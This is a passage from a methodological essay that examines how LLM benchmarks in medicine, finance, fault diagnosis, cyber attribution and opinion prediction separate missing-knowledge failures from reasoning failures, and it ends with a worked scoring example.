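The two smallest groups could be mostly noise. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of its results changed. We therefore can't tell from 26 pairs whether a clause ever misled a model. Recall failures were much too common for noise to explain them.

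An earlier version of the test had found 168 reasoning failures. In many of them, the model had given the right answer in different words, such as "the entire limb" where the answer key had "entire_limb". Epstein gave nine of these questions a list of options to choose from, and their reasoning failures fell from 107 to 16. Part of the drop may be because the lists made the questions easier. Still, requiring answers to match the key exactly had probably made some models look bad at reasoning.

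The same error can be a recall failure in Epstein's sense and an adjudication failure in a log. Suppose a model writes down both the current rule and an older one, then chooses the older one. Someone searching the log would find the right answer and classify the error as an adjudication failure. But adding the clause would probably correct the error, so it would count as a recall failure in the paired test. Both classifications are reasonable, because the model thought of the right rule but didn't know enough to choose it.

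### Outdated knowledge

Epstein warns that a recall failure shows only that the model didn't produce the current rule unaided. The model may have learned an earlier version. For example, one question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Without the relevant clause, all 28 models answered wrongly, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. All 28 answered correctly when given the clause.

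Epstein also looked at where the wrong answers that ten models gave in July 2026 came from. Epstein could classify 153 of them, of which 66% matched a superseded Australian rule, 22% matched another country's rule and 12% matched no rule. Another 418 remained unclassified, so these proportions may not hold for all the errors. The prompt didn't give the date, so a model that had learned two versions of a rule had to work out which was current.

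The supplied fact can be out of date too. One question was about how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein's original key gave ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review, but a 2020 guideline had reduced the ten years to five. Nineteen models gave the current figure without the supplied fact and were marked wrong. The clause supplied with the question also stated the old rule, so a model would have gained the mark by switching to it from the current one. Epstein later corrected the key and discarded the results obtained with that clause.

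### Clauses that give the answer away, and clauses that models ignore

Another question describes a medical practice that wants to quote patients' Google reviews on its website. The model has to say whether the law allows this and give the maximum penalty for an individual. The relevant clause forbids testimonials and gives the penalty as $60,000. Only 12 of the 28 models answered correctly without seeing the clause, but all 28 did with it. A model could copy the penalty from the clause, so this result is weak evidence that it could apply the rule to a harder case.

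Epstein checked how much this affected the results. On 37 questions, the clause contained part of the answer word for word. Recall failures made up 92% of the failed pairs on those questions and 81% on the others, so the main finding doesn't depend on this kind of copying. But the check didn't cover the yes-or-no parts of answers, which a clause can settle without containing "yes" or "no".

Models can also fail to use the facts they are given. One question depended on a clause that allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances". Eleven models answered correctly without the clause, and 15 did with it. The other 13 answered that no exception applied, although the clause provided for one. They may have misread it, or they may have relied on a different rule from their training. The paired test counts both as reasoning failures, though the second is partly a problem with knowledge.

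### Adding a formula to a finance problem

Outside medicine, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, gave two models 200 finance problems that each required one formula. They first asked the question alone, then added the values to use, then added the formula as well. They put irrelevant text in the less helpful prompts so that extra length alone wouldn't explain the results:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
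|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Question and values | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| Question, values and formula | 85.9% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues describe moving down this table as adding knowledge and moving up as removing it. They conclude that missing knowledge is often the root cause of a wrong answer. But about half of the improvement came from the values, which a model could get from the question.

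One problem asks for the annual growth rate of a fund that rose from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan between the start of 2022 and 7 April 2025. It also includes irrelevant figures, such as the average price-to-earnings ratio of similar funds. The more helpful prompt singles out the two amounts and gives the number of years as three. This removes part of the reasoning, because the model no longer has to work out which figures matter.

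The prompt also tells the model to assume a period of three years, which is debatable. Three years gives the official growth rate of about 10.2%, but the exact period is more than three and a quarter years, which gives about 9.4%. A model that used the exact dates would be marked wrong until it received this prompt.

The formula itself added 13.5 points for Qwen and 12.0 for GPT-4o. These gains are a better estimate of the effect of missing knowledge, although a formula can also help a model retrieve something it had already stored.

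### When a judge model chooses the missing fact

In their main test, Dou and colleagues had a judge model compare each wrong answer with a reference solution, identify the first mistake, and write down the knowledge that seemed to be missing. The tested model then tried again with this knowledge. Dou and colleagues attributed the original mistake to missing knowledge if the second attempt was right or first went wrong at a later step, and to reasoning if it went wrong at the same step again.

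The supplied knowledge can amount to a correction. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate of 6% to calculate monthly payments. The judge wrote that the calculation needed the monthly rate, not the annual one. The model may have known this already and made a slip, but if it succeeded on the second attempt, the error would count as a lack of knowledge.

A model might also succeed on a second attempt without help. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in the experiment described at the start by comparing relevant hints with unrelated ones. Dou and colleagues could have used a similar comparison to find out how many errors disappear when a model simply tries again.

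Their published scores imply that the method attributed roughly 40% to 55% of each of the 18 models' errors to missing knowledge. Those shares are far below the 86% in the Australian test, as we might expect with calculation problems. GPT-4o got 31.5% of all answers wrong, including about 15% of all answers that were wrong for lack of knowledge.

Dou and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is what limits the best models, partly because their "reasoning score" closely follows accuracy. But that score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Accuracy is calculated from the same number of right answers, so the two scores would tend to rise and fall together anyway.

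### Borrowing facts from a stronger model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, took the facts from another model's reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer science questions, extracted the general statements from its traces, and gave these to smaller models along with the questions. For comparison, they also gave each small model the facts from its own traces. These are the results on the difficult science questions in GPQA:

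| Facts supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| From the model's own trace | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| From DeepSeek-R1's trace | 47.2% | 43.6% |

With R1's facts, both models beat versions of themselves that had extra training in reasoning but no supplied facts. The trained versions also improved when given R1's facts, scoring between 52.5% and 54.7%.

Li and colleagues point out that the facts could have been new to the small models, or already stored but hard to retrieve. They took a version of Qwen trained only on mathematical reasoning and extracted the facts from its traces. Asked about these facts directly, the original Qwen answered about as many correctly as the trained version did. Yet supplying them raised the original's score on a set of MMLU-Pro questions to 63.7%, from 59.0% with its own facts, so a supplied fact can help a model that already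 has it.

The facts may also have given away some answers. One question asks which of four structures a gene therapy does not involve. R1's list of facts includes statements that two of them, R-loops and the polyA tail, play no direct part in the relevant process, which would help a model eliminate the other two options. The facts from Qwen's trace include a more explicit statement, that the process "does not involve R-loops".

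Li and colleagues reviewed the facts from 300 traces and reported that none revealed the answer. They also argue that if the facts had leaked answers, a model's score would have changed when it received its own facts. But any answer leaked by a model's own facts would be the one it had already given, right or wrong, so its score would stay much the same.

In another check, they mixed in facts from five other questions on the same subject, and the benefit remained. The extra facts make the useful ones harder to pick out, but any that point to the answer are still there. A stricter test would remove every statement that rules an option in or out.

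### Does the reference in RECON supply knowledge or reasoning?

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) uses a program to generate case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens about invented crimes, medical incidents and financial frauds. In a typical question, investigators have found a contaminated sample, and the model must work out which conclusions no longer hold and which still have independent support. Eight models that read the whole file averaged 14.8%.

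A reference system that Arya calls the Oracle scored 54.2%. It received the structured data behind the file instead of the written version. This data included the correct links between pieces of evidence and the conclusions that depend on them.

The two averages cover different models, because Arya tested the reference with only GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Those two averaged 17.8% with the written file, so a fairer comparison gives a difference of about 36 points, not 39.

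When comparing types of question, Arya attributes the largest differences to trouble finding the evidence, but later it describes the overall difference as an improvement in reasoning provided by the structure. The second interpretation seems closer to the truth. The models already had every entry, but they had to work out which conclusions depended on the contaminated sample. The structured data contains those links, so the models have much less reasoning to do.

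The results by question type support this. On questions about what collapses after a discovery like the contaminated sample, the best score rose from 18.2% with the written file to 81.8% with the structured data. On simpler questions about times and events, the best score fell from 35.3% to 23.5%. Arya suggests that the structured version omits narrative detail that these questions need. If the reference mainly supplied missing facts, we would expect the simpler questions to benefit too.

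Arya also tested systems that search the file and show the model only selected excerpts. Accuracy was 20.6% when the excerpts contained all the required evidence and 1.3% when they didn't. The evidence clearly helped, but models given it in ordinary prose still scored far below 54.2%. The comparison is rough, because the evidence may be easier to find for some kinds of question. A better test would give the models exactly the relevant passages in their original wording, without the links.

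### How a gap can be −56 points

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) studies a system that has to find its own evidence in a company's synthetic accounting records to explain why a payment doesn't match the bank's records. The system chooses from 15 causes, such as a duplicate invoice, or decides that nothing is wrong. One program fetches records, and then GPT-5.6 Sol makes the diagnosis.

Ghawate compared two ways of retrieving documents. When the program searched for records with similar text, accuracy was 2.1%, and the model usually replied that it didn't have enough evidence. When the program followed recorded links, such as those connecting an invoice to its payment, accuracy was 72.4%. The model and its instructions stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the choice of records mattered.

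For the second method, Ghawate also checked whether the program had fetched sufficient evidence in each case. The standard came from the known cause of the problem, and the system never saw it. Nine of the 437 cases were technical failures. The other 428 divide as follows:

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | 64 | 15 |
| Insufficient evidence | 254 | 95 |

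Ghawate calls the 95 cases retrieval failures, meaning that the program didn't fetch the required records. The 15 cases are reasoning failures.

If we calculate the gap using sufficient evidence in place of recall, we get −55.8 points, because the evidence was sufficient in only 79 of the 428 cases (18.5%) and the diagnosis was right in 318 (74.3%). This is the same as subtracting the 254 right diagnoses made without sufficient evidence from the 15 reasoning failures, where the diagnosis was wrong despite sufficient evidence. The result is −239 cases, which doesn't show how many reasoning failures there were.

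Almasoud's recall instead measures whether the correct answer is among the candidates. The prompt here listed all 16 possible answers, so if we treat that list as the candidate pool, recall is 100% and the gap is 25.7 points. The same diagnoses can therefore give a gap of −55.8 or +25.7 points, although Ghawate identified reasoning failures in only 3.5% of the cases.

### Was the evidence really insufficient?

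Ghawate suggests several reasons why so many diagnoses were right without sufficient evidence. The records may have contained redundant clues, the model may have used shortcuts, or the standard may have required more evidence than a diagnosis needs. For example, two nearly identical invoices might be enough to recognise a duplicate, but an auditor would want further records to prove it.

A looser standard requires all the listed records but drops some stricter conditions, such as evidence that an expected record doesn't exist. The system met this looser standard in 159 of the 437 cases. Under it, the gap would still be about −36 points.

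It's also unclear how many of the 95 retrieval failures happened because evidence was missing. Of these failures, 69 involved three causes that the system never diagnosed correctly. One was a bank transaction with no counterpart in the company's records. Following links can't fetch a record that doesn't exist, so the retrieval method plausibly explains these errors.

For the remaining causes, the model was right in 254 of 280 cases without sufficient evidence (91%) and in 64 of 79 with it (81%). This makes missing evidence a doubtful explanation for the 26 errors in the first group, though it doesn't show that better evidence made the model worse, because the two groups contained different cases. Ghawate could test the explanation by supplying the missing records in those 26 cases and asking again.

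### Labels assigned afterwards

Researchers can also have experts or a judge model read a wrong answer and label its cause. This works on old logs and can identify a specific mistake, such as using an annual interest rate. But the labels can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them.

Dou and colleagues had financial experts check how often a judge model named the right cause of an error. OpenAI's o1, asked directly, was right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B was right 53% of the time when the task was split into smaller parts, and making it write out its reasoning raised this to 93%. The experts reviewed labels the models had already produced, so a plausible explanation may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the difference is large enough that two studies of the same errors could reach opposite conclusions about the main cause.

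Li and colleagues selected 1,260 questions for difficult reasoning, choosing ones that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong on a low reasoning setting and right on a high one. To check the selection, they gave GPT-4.1 both answers to each question and had it label the cause of the failure as reasoning, knowledge, both or unclear. GPT-4.1 labelled 91% of the failures as reasoning, and Li and colleagues got 90% when they labelled a sample themselves.

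The prompt may have encouraged this result, because its wording suggested an explanation before the judge, GPT-4.1, had read either answer. GPT-4.1 was told that the right answer came from a "high-reasoning model" and the wrong one from a "low-reasoning model", and was then asked why the low-reasoning model had failed.

The two answers alone also don't establish why the model failed on the low setting. Gekhman and colleagues found that extra reasoning can help a model recall a simple fact, so a model that succeeds on the high setting may not have been able to recall the necessary facts on the low one. Supplying those facts on the low setting would be more informative, because if the model still failed, missing knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

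Kim and colleagues combined labels with supplied facts in this way for their Korean exam questions. An error that persists after the facts are supplied is still ambiguous if the model did not use what it was given, as happened when 13 models missed the exception in the Australian clause.

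## Applying the measure to fault-finding, attribution and opinion prediction

Diagnosis suits the reasoning gap because it usually meets four conditions:

- The answer has a name, so researchers can look for it in a log.
- There are many possible answers, so the right one is unlikely to appear by luck.
- The system writes down alternatives, so a rejected answer leaves some text behind.
- Researchers know the right answer, or at least have a good enough one to score against.

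Other tasks often fail at least one of these conditions, and the gap may then measure something else.

### Faults in driverless trucks

Two engineers may name the same software fault differently, one by the file that contains the mistake and the other by what the code does wrong. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, where they tested a multi-agent system on 12 past incidents with driverless mining trucks. Up to five language-model analysts studied each incident separately, using different methods. The system then merged their hypotheses and ranked them, favouring those that several analysts had reached.

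For each incident, Seegers and colleagues checked whether each of the top three hypotheses pointed to the code that engineers had changed to fix the fault. Two engineers and two judge models also compared each hypothesis with the fix and rated it from 1 to 5. A hypothesis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, which meant that it identified the right defect, even if it explained the mechanism incompletely.

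If we treat the three hypotheses as the candidate pool and the top one as the final answer, the results are:

| Standard for a correct hypothesis | Cases with one in the top three | Cases with one ranked first | Gap (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right module | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Right file | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Right function | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| More lenient expert | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Stricter expert | 4 | 2 | 2 |
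| GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The gap hardly changes with the standard used to judge hypotheses correct, but recall ranges from 4 cases to 11, which can reverse the conclusion about what went wrong. By the module standard, the system's top hypothesis was wrong in three cases, and in two of those a correct one was ranked lower, so better ranking would be the priority. By the stricter expert's ratings, the top hypothesis was wrong in ten cases, and in eight of those none of the system's three hypotheses was correct, so finding better hypotheses would matter more.

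Mixing the standards is even worse. If we took recall from the module standard and accuracy from the stricter expert, the gap would be nine cases, or 75 percentage points, and the reverse would give minus five cases. Almasoud's study has a milder version of this problem.

The standards disagree partly because a hypothesis can identify the right code for the wrong reason. In three cases the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither expert accepted its explanation. In another case, where the fix covered 17 files, both experts accepted the top hypothesis, although none of the three hypotheses identified any of the changed code.

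One expert was also stricter, accepting a hypothesis in only four of the nine cases where the other did. If a rating of 3 (naming the right subsystem or a real contributing factor) had been enough, both experts would have accepted a hypothesis in eight cases. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a hypothesis in the same nine cases as the lenient expert, but it had also generated the hypotheses and might have favoured its own.

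Twelve cases are too few to estimate the gap precisely. Even if everyone agreed that the system had ranked a correct hypothesis too low in two of them, the true rate could be from about 2% to 48%. It's also unclear how much the ranking helped. By the lenient expert's judgements, a correct hypothesis came first in seven of nine cases, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order, but by the stricter expert's judgements, the ranking did no better than random.

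### A right answer that only one analyst found

One incident shows how a ranking rule can cause an adjudication failure. A truck briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit near the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so exceeding the limit switched the search off. The person who reported the problem blamed the speed control instead.

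Only one analyst worked this out. All four raters accepted its hypothesis, but the system favoured hypotheses supported by several analysts and ranked it third. The lenient expert also accepted the top-ranked hypothesis, which pointed to none of the code in the fix. The case is therefore a success by that expert's ratings and an adjudication failure by every other standard under which a hypothesis was accepted.

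The study may have missed other cases like this because the raters saw only the top three hypotheses. If the right one was ranked fourth, the case would look like a retrieval failure. Scoring every hypothesis the analysts submitted would avoid this.

Seegers and colleagues also gave a single agent the same model and tools and asked it for three ranked hypotheses. It named the right file in eight cases and ranked it first in six, a gap of two cases by the file standard. The multi-agent system found the right file in two more cases but had the same gap. It cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Seegers and colleagues note that a difference of two cases could come from variation between runs.

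### Fixing on one explanation too early

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied faults in cloud software, where a failure in one service can cause alerts in many others. They ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models. Each diagnosis had to give three ranked hypotheses, each stating the fault's location and type.

These are the results for Qwen3-32B on one of the two systems, when it saw all the information at once:

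| Standard | Top hypothesis right | Any of the three right | Gap (points) | Three random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 36% | 52% | 16 | 30% |
| Fault type | 42% | 51% | 9 | 60% |
| Both | 31% | 36% | 5 | 6% |

There were only five types of fault, so three different types picked at random would include the right one 60% of the time. The model did worse than this, probably because its three hypotheses often shared a type. Recall for fault type alone is therefore almost no evidence of what the model knew. The combined standard is much more informative, because random guesses would rarely get both the location and the type right.

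Riddell and colleagues also had GPT-5 read 3,073 of the traces and label 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One of them, anchoring bias, means settling on a hypothesis too soon and neglecting the alternatives. Correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common in traces with this label. Harder faults might cause both anchoring and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that anchoring caused the errors.

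Searching the three hypotheses wouldn't reveal this problem. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added a second and third hypothesis because the task required them. The list therefore doesn't show which possibilities a model considered before it settled on one. If a hypothesis added at the end is right, the error looks like an adjudication failure. If none of the three is right, it looks like a retrieval failure, even if the model could have found the answer with a longer search.

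One way to test for anchoring is to have the model list several possible faults before it investigates any of them. If that list had higher recall than one of the same length written at the end, anchoring on an early guess would be a likely cause of some of the missing answers.

### Naming the group behind a cyberattack

Attributing a cyberattack meets most of the conditions for using the reasoning gap. The answer is the name of a group, there are many groups to choose from, and security researchers have published attributions to score against. But the scoring has to treat aliases, such as Sednit and APT28, as the same group.

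Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that scoring rules of this kind can change which models look best. They compared two pairs of similar tasks from two collections of cybersecurity tests. One collection was AthenaBench, the source of the cyberattack cases in *AbductionBench*. The same ten models ranked quite differently on the two tasks in each pair, with rank agreement of 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They attribute this largely to differences in how the tests handled aliases and partial credit.

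Salimi and colleagues used a judge model to handle aliases, but their version of the task records only one name at a time. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the models gave the same name after every instalment of evidence. They changed a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven episodes.

The gap in a log like this will be close to zero, because the models rarely name the right culprit and then drop it. This doesn't show that they weighed alternatives well, because they had no opportunity to write any down. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchored on their first explanation. But the models may instead have known too little about the true culprit to recognise it from the later evidence. Qwen3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of episodes but never finished with the right one.

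Asking the models for three ranked names after each instalment would help distinguish these explanations. If the true culprit often stayed in second place as the evidence for it accumulated, the models would probably be adjusting their rankings too little in response to new evidence. If it never appeared among the three, missing knowledge would be more likely.

### Writing an explanation and choosing one

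*AbductionBench* covers ten fields and scores two abilities separately: writing an explanation and choosing one from a list. Two of its datasets include both: ART, whose scores appeared earlier, and e-CARE. The scores below are averages across the systems tested. The middle column estimates how often they would choose correctly without lucky guesses, on the assumption that a system either knows the answer or picks randomly between two options:

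| Dataset | Choosing | Choosing, adjusted for guessing | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 65.6% | 47.5% |

The adjustment reduces the difference from 46 points to 31 for ART and from 35 to 18 for e-CARE. Some of the remaining difference comes from the scoring. In one ART question, a man's wife has a public holiday, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The options are that they spent the day cycling at a lake or that they had no time to do anything. A model that had to write its own explanation might reasonably suggest a long hike. But the judge model had instructions to reject any explanation whose cause differed from the reference, so it would probably mark the hike wrong.

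The e-CARE comparison may have another problem. In the original dataset's choosing task, the model picks which of two options caused something. In the writing task, it is given both the cause and the effect and has to explain what connects them. If *AbductionBench* kept this difference, the two scores are for different questions.

Neither difference is a reasoning gap, because nobody searched the models' own candidates for the right explanation. Accuracy at choosing from supplied options isn't a conversion rate either. There are several reasons why a model might be good at choosing from such a list and bad at judging its own ideas:

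- The list always contains a right answer. A model's own list may not, and the model then has to recognise that every candidate is wrong.
- The wrong options may be easy to dismiss. "We did not have time to do anything" sits badly with a day off. A model's own wrong candidates are ones it found plausible enough to write down.
- The model usually knows how many options are right. When the instructions allowed more than one choice, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points.

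Jev, a system that chooses from a list but doesn't write explanations, provides more evidence that these abilities are separate. It scored 86.7% on the ART choosing task, slightly above the average, but only 36.0% on long detective stories, compared with 73.3% for the best language model.

Listing the possible answers in a question also makes a trace harder to interpret. In one of the detective stories, GPT-5.6-Luna called the murderer, Justin Tanner, "a likely suspect" and then named someone else. The trace mentioned all four suspects, but none of its steps ruled anyone in or out. Finding Tanner's name with a keyword search would be little evidence that the model had considered the right answer, because the question had already listed his name. The phrase "a likely suspect" is better evidence.

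To measure how well a model judges its own explanations, researchers could have it write several, save the list, and ask it to choose one. They could then add the right explanation to any list that lacked it and repeat the test, to see whether the model can recognise a good explanation that it hadn't thought of.

### Predicting someone's opinion

Predicting a person's opinion usually involves fewer possible answers. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which position a user of the discussion site Hacker News would take in a new discussion. The models received the user's earlier comments and a list of positions, which averaged about six per discussion.

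Two of the methods they tested work quite differently. In Verbalized Sampling, a model suggests four varied responses and estimates the probability of each, and the most probable becomes the prediction. In Universal Self-Consistency, a model answers four times independently and then picks the answer that best represents what the attempts agree on. These are the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash on 781 predictions:

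| Method | Coverage | Conversion rate | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% | 47.7 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% | 6.5 |

Multiplying coverage by the conversion rate gives an accuracy of 25.5% for Verbalized Sampling (0.732 × 0.348) and 27.4% for Universal Self-Consistency (0.338 × 0.81). The second figure differs slightly from the published one because of rounding. The two methods have very different reasoning gaps but nearly the same accuracy. Neither beat a single direct answer, which was right 27.5% of the time.

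Verbalized Sampling's coverage of 73.2% is weak evidence that it is good at finding the right position, because it suggested nearly four different positions per question. Four positions picked at random from a list of six would include the right one about 67% of the time. Its conversion rate is also not far above the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four positions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's probability estimates carried little information about which position was right.

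Universal Self-Consistency's conversion rate was high mostly because it had fewer positions to choose from. Its four attempts usually agreed, producing only about 1.3 different positions per question. Choosing randomly among these would give a conversion rate of roughly 78%, close to the actual 81%, so this method wasn't clearly better at choosing than the first.

The meaning of the right answer is also in some doubt here. GPT-5.5 assigned the correct labels by reading what each user later wrote. A model might know the user's history well and judge it sensibly, but still be wrong because the user did something unexpected. The gap could include this error as an adjudication failure if the user's actual position was among the candidates. Testing how well people predict the same positions from the same comments would provide a useful comparison.

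### A worked example

Suppose a company has records of 200 past website outages and knows the cause of each. Its engineers want to find out why a model often names the wrong cause. They could proceed as follows:

1. They define a match. A hypothesis is correct only if it names both the right component and the right fault, such as "the payment service ran out of memory". "The payment service failed" isn't enough. They list the other names for each component, and two engineers try the rule separately on 30 hypotheses from outages outside the test. They clarify the rule wherever they disagree.
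2. They collect the candidates. The model reads the evidence for each outage and writes five different hypotheses. The prompt doesn't list the possible causes, and the engineers save the five hypotheses as the candidate pool.
3. They collect the final answer. In a separate request, the model sees the same evidence and its own five hypotheses, and names one cause. It may give a cause that isn't on the list.
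4. They score everything by the same rule. The engineers mark the candidates and final answers in random order, without knowing which is which. They give no half credit.
5. They count all four kinds of case.

Imagine that they get these results:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the pool | 90 | 40 |
| Correct answer not in the pool | 10 | 60 |

Recall is 130/200, or 65%, and accuracy is 100/200, or 50%. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22 by the formula for paired results. The model rejected a correct hypothesis in 40 cases, or 20% of the total, but the gap is smaller than 20 points because the model also gave ten right answers that weren't in the pool.

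The conversion rate is 90/130, or 69%. Random choice would give 20% if each of those pools had one correct hypothesis among its five, so the model is clearly better than chance at choosing. The engineers should also ask the model for a single answer without a list. If that answer were also right about half the time, listing the candidates would have helped them study the errors without making the model more accurate.

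They should then score the same answers by a looser rule, such as accepting any hypothesis that names the right component. The table might become:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the pool | 118 | 34 |
| Correct answer not in the pool | 12 | 36 |

Under the strict rule, 60 of the 100 wrong answers are retrieval failures. Under the looser rule, 36 of 70 are, so the two kinds of failure are almost equally common. In the other 24 of the original 60 cases, the model named the right component, in the pool or in its final answer, but never the exact fault. Those cases might need more detailed evidence about the component rather than a wider search.

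The 36 cases in which the model never named the right component need a different test. The engineers could supply the missing information and ask again, then compare the result with one where they add irrelevant text of the same length instead. For the 40 cases in which the model rejected a fully correct hypothesis, they could repeat the final choice several times, reordering the candidates each time. If its choice often changed, the original rejection may have had little to do with the evidence.
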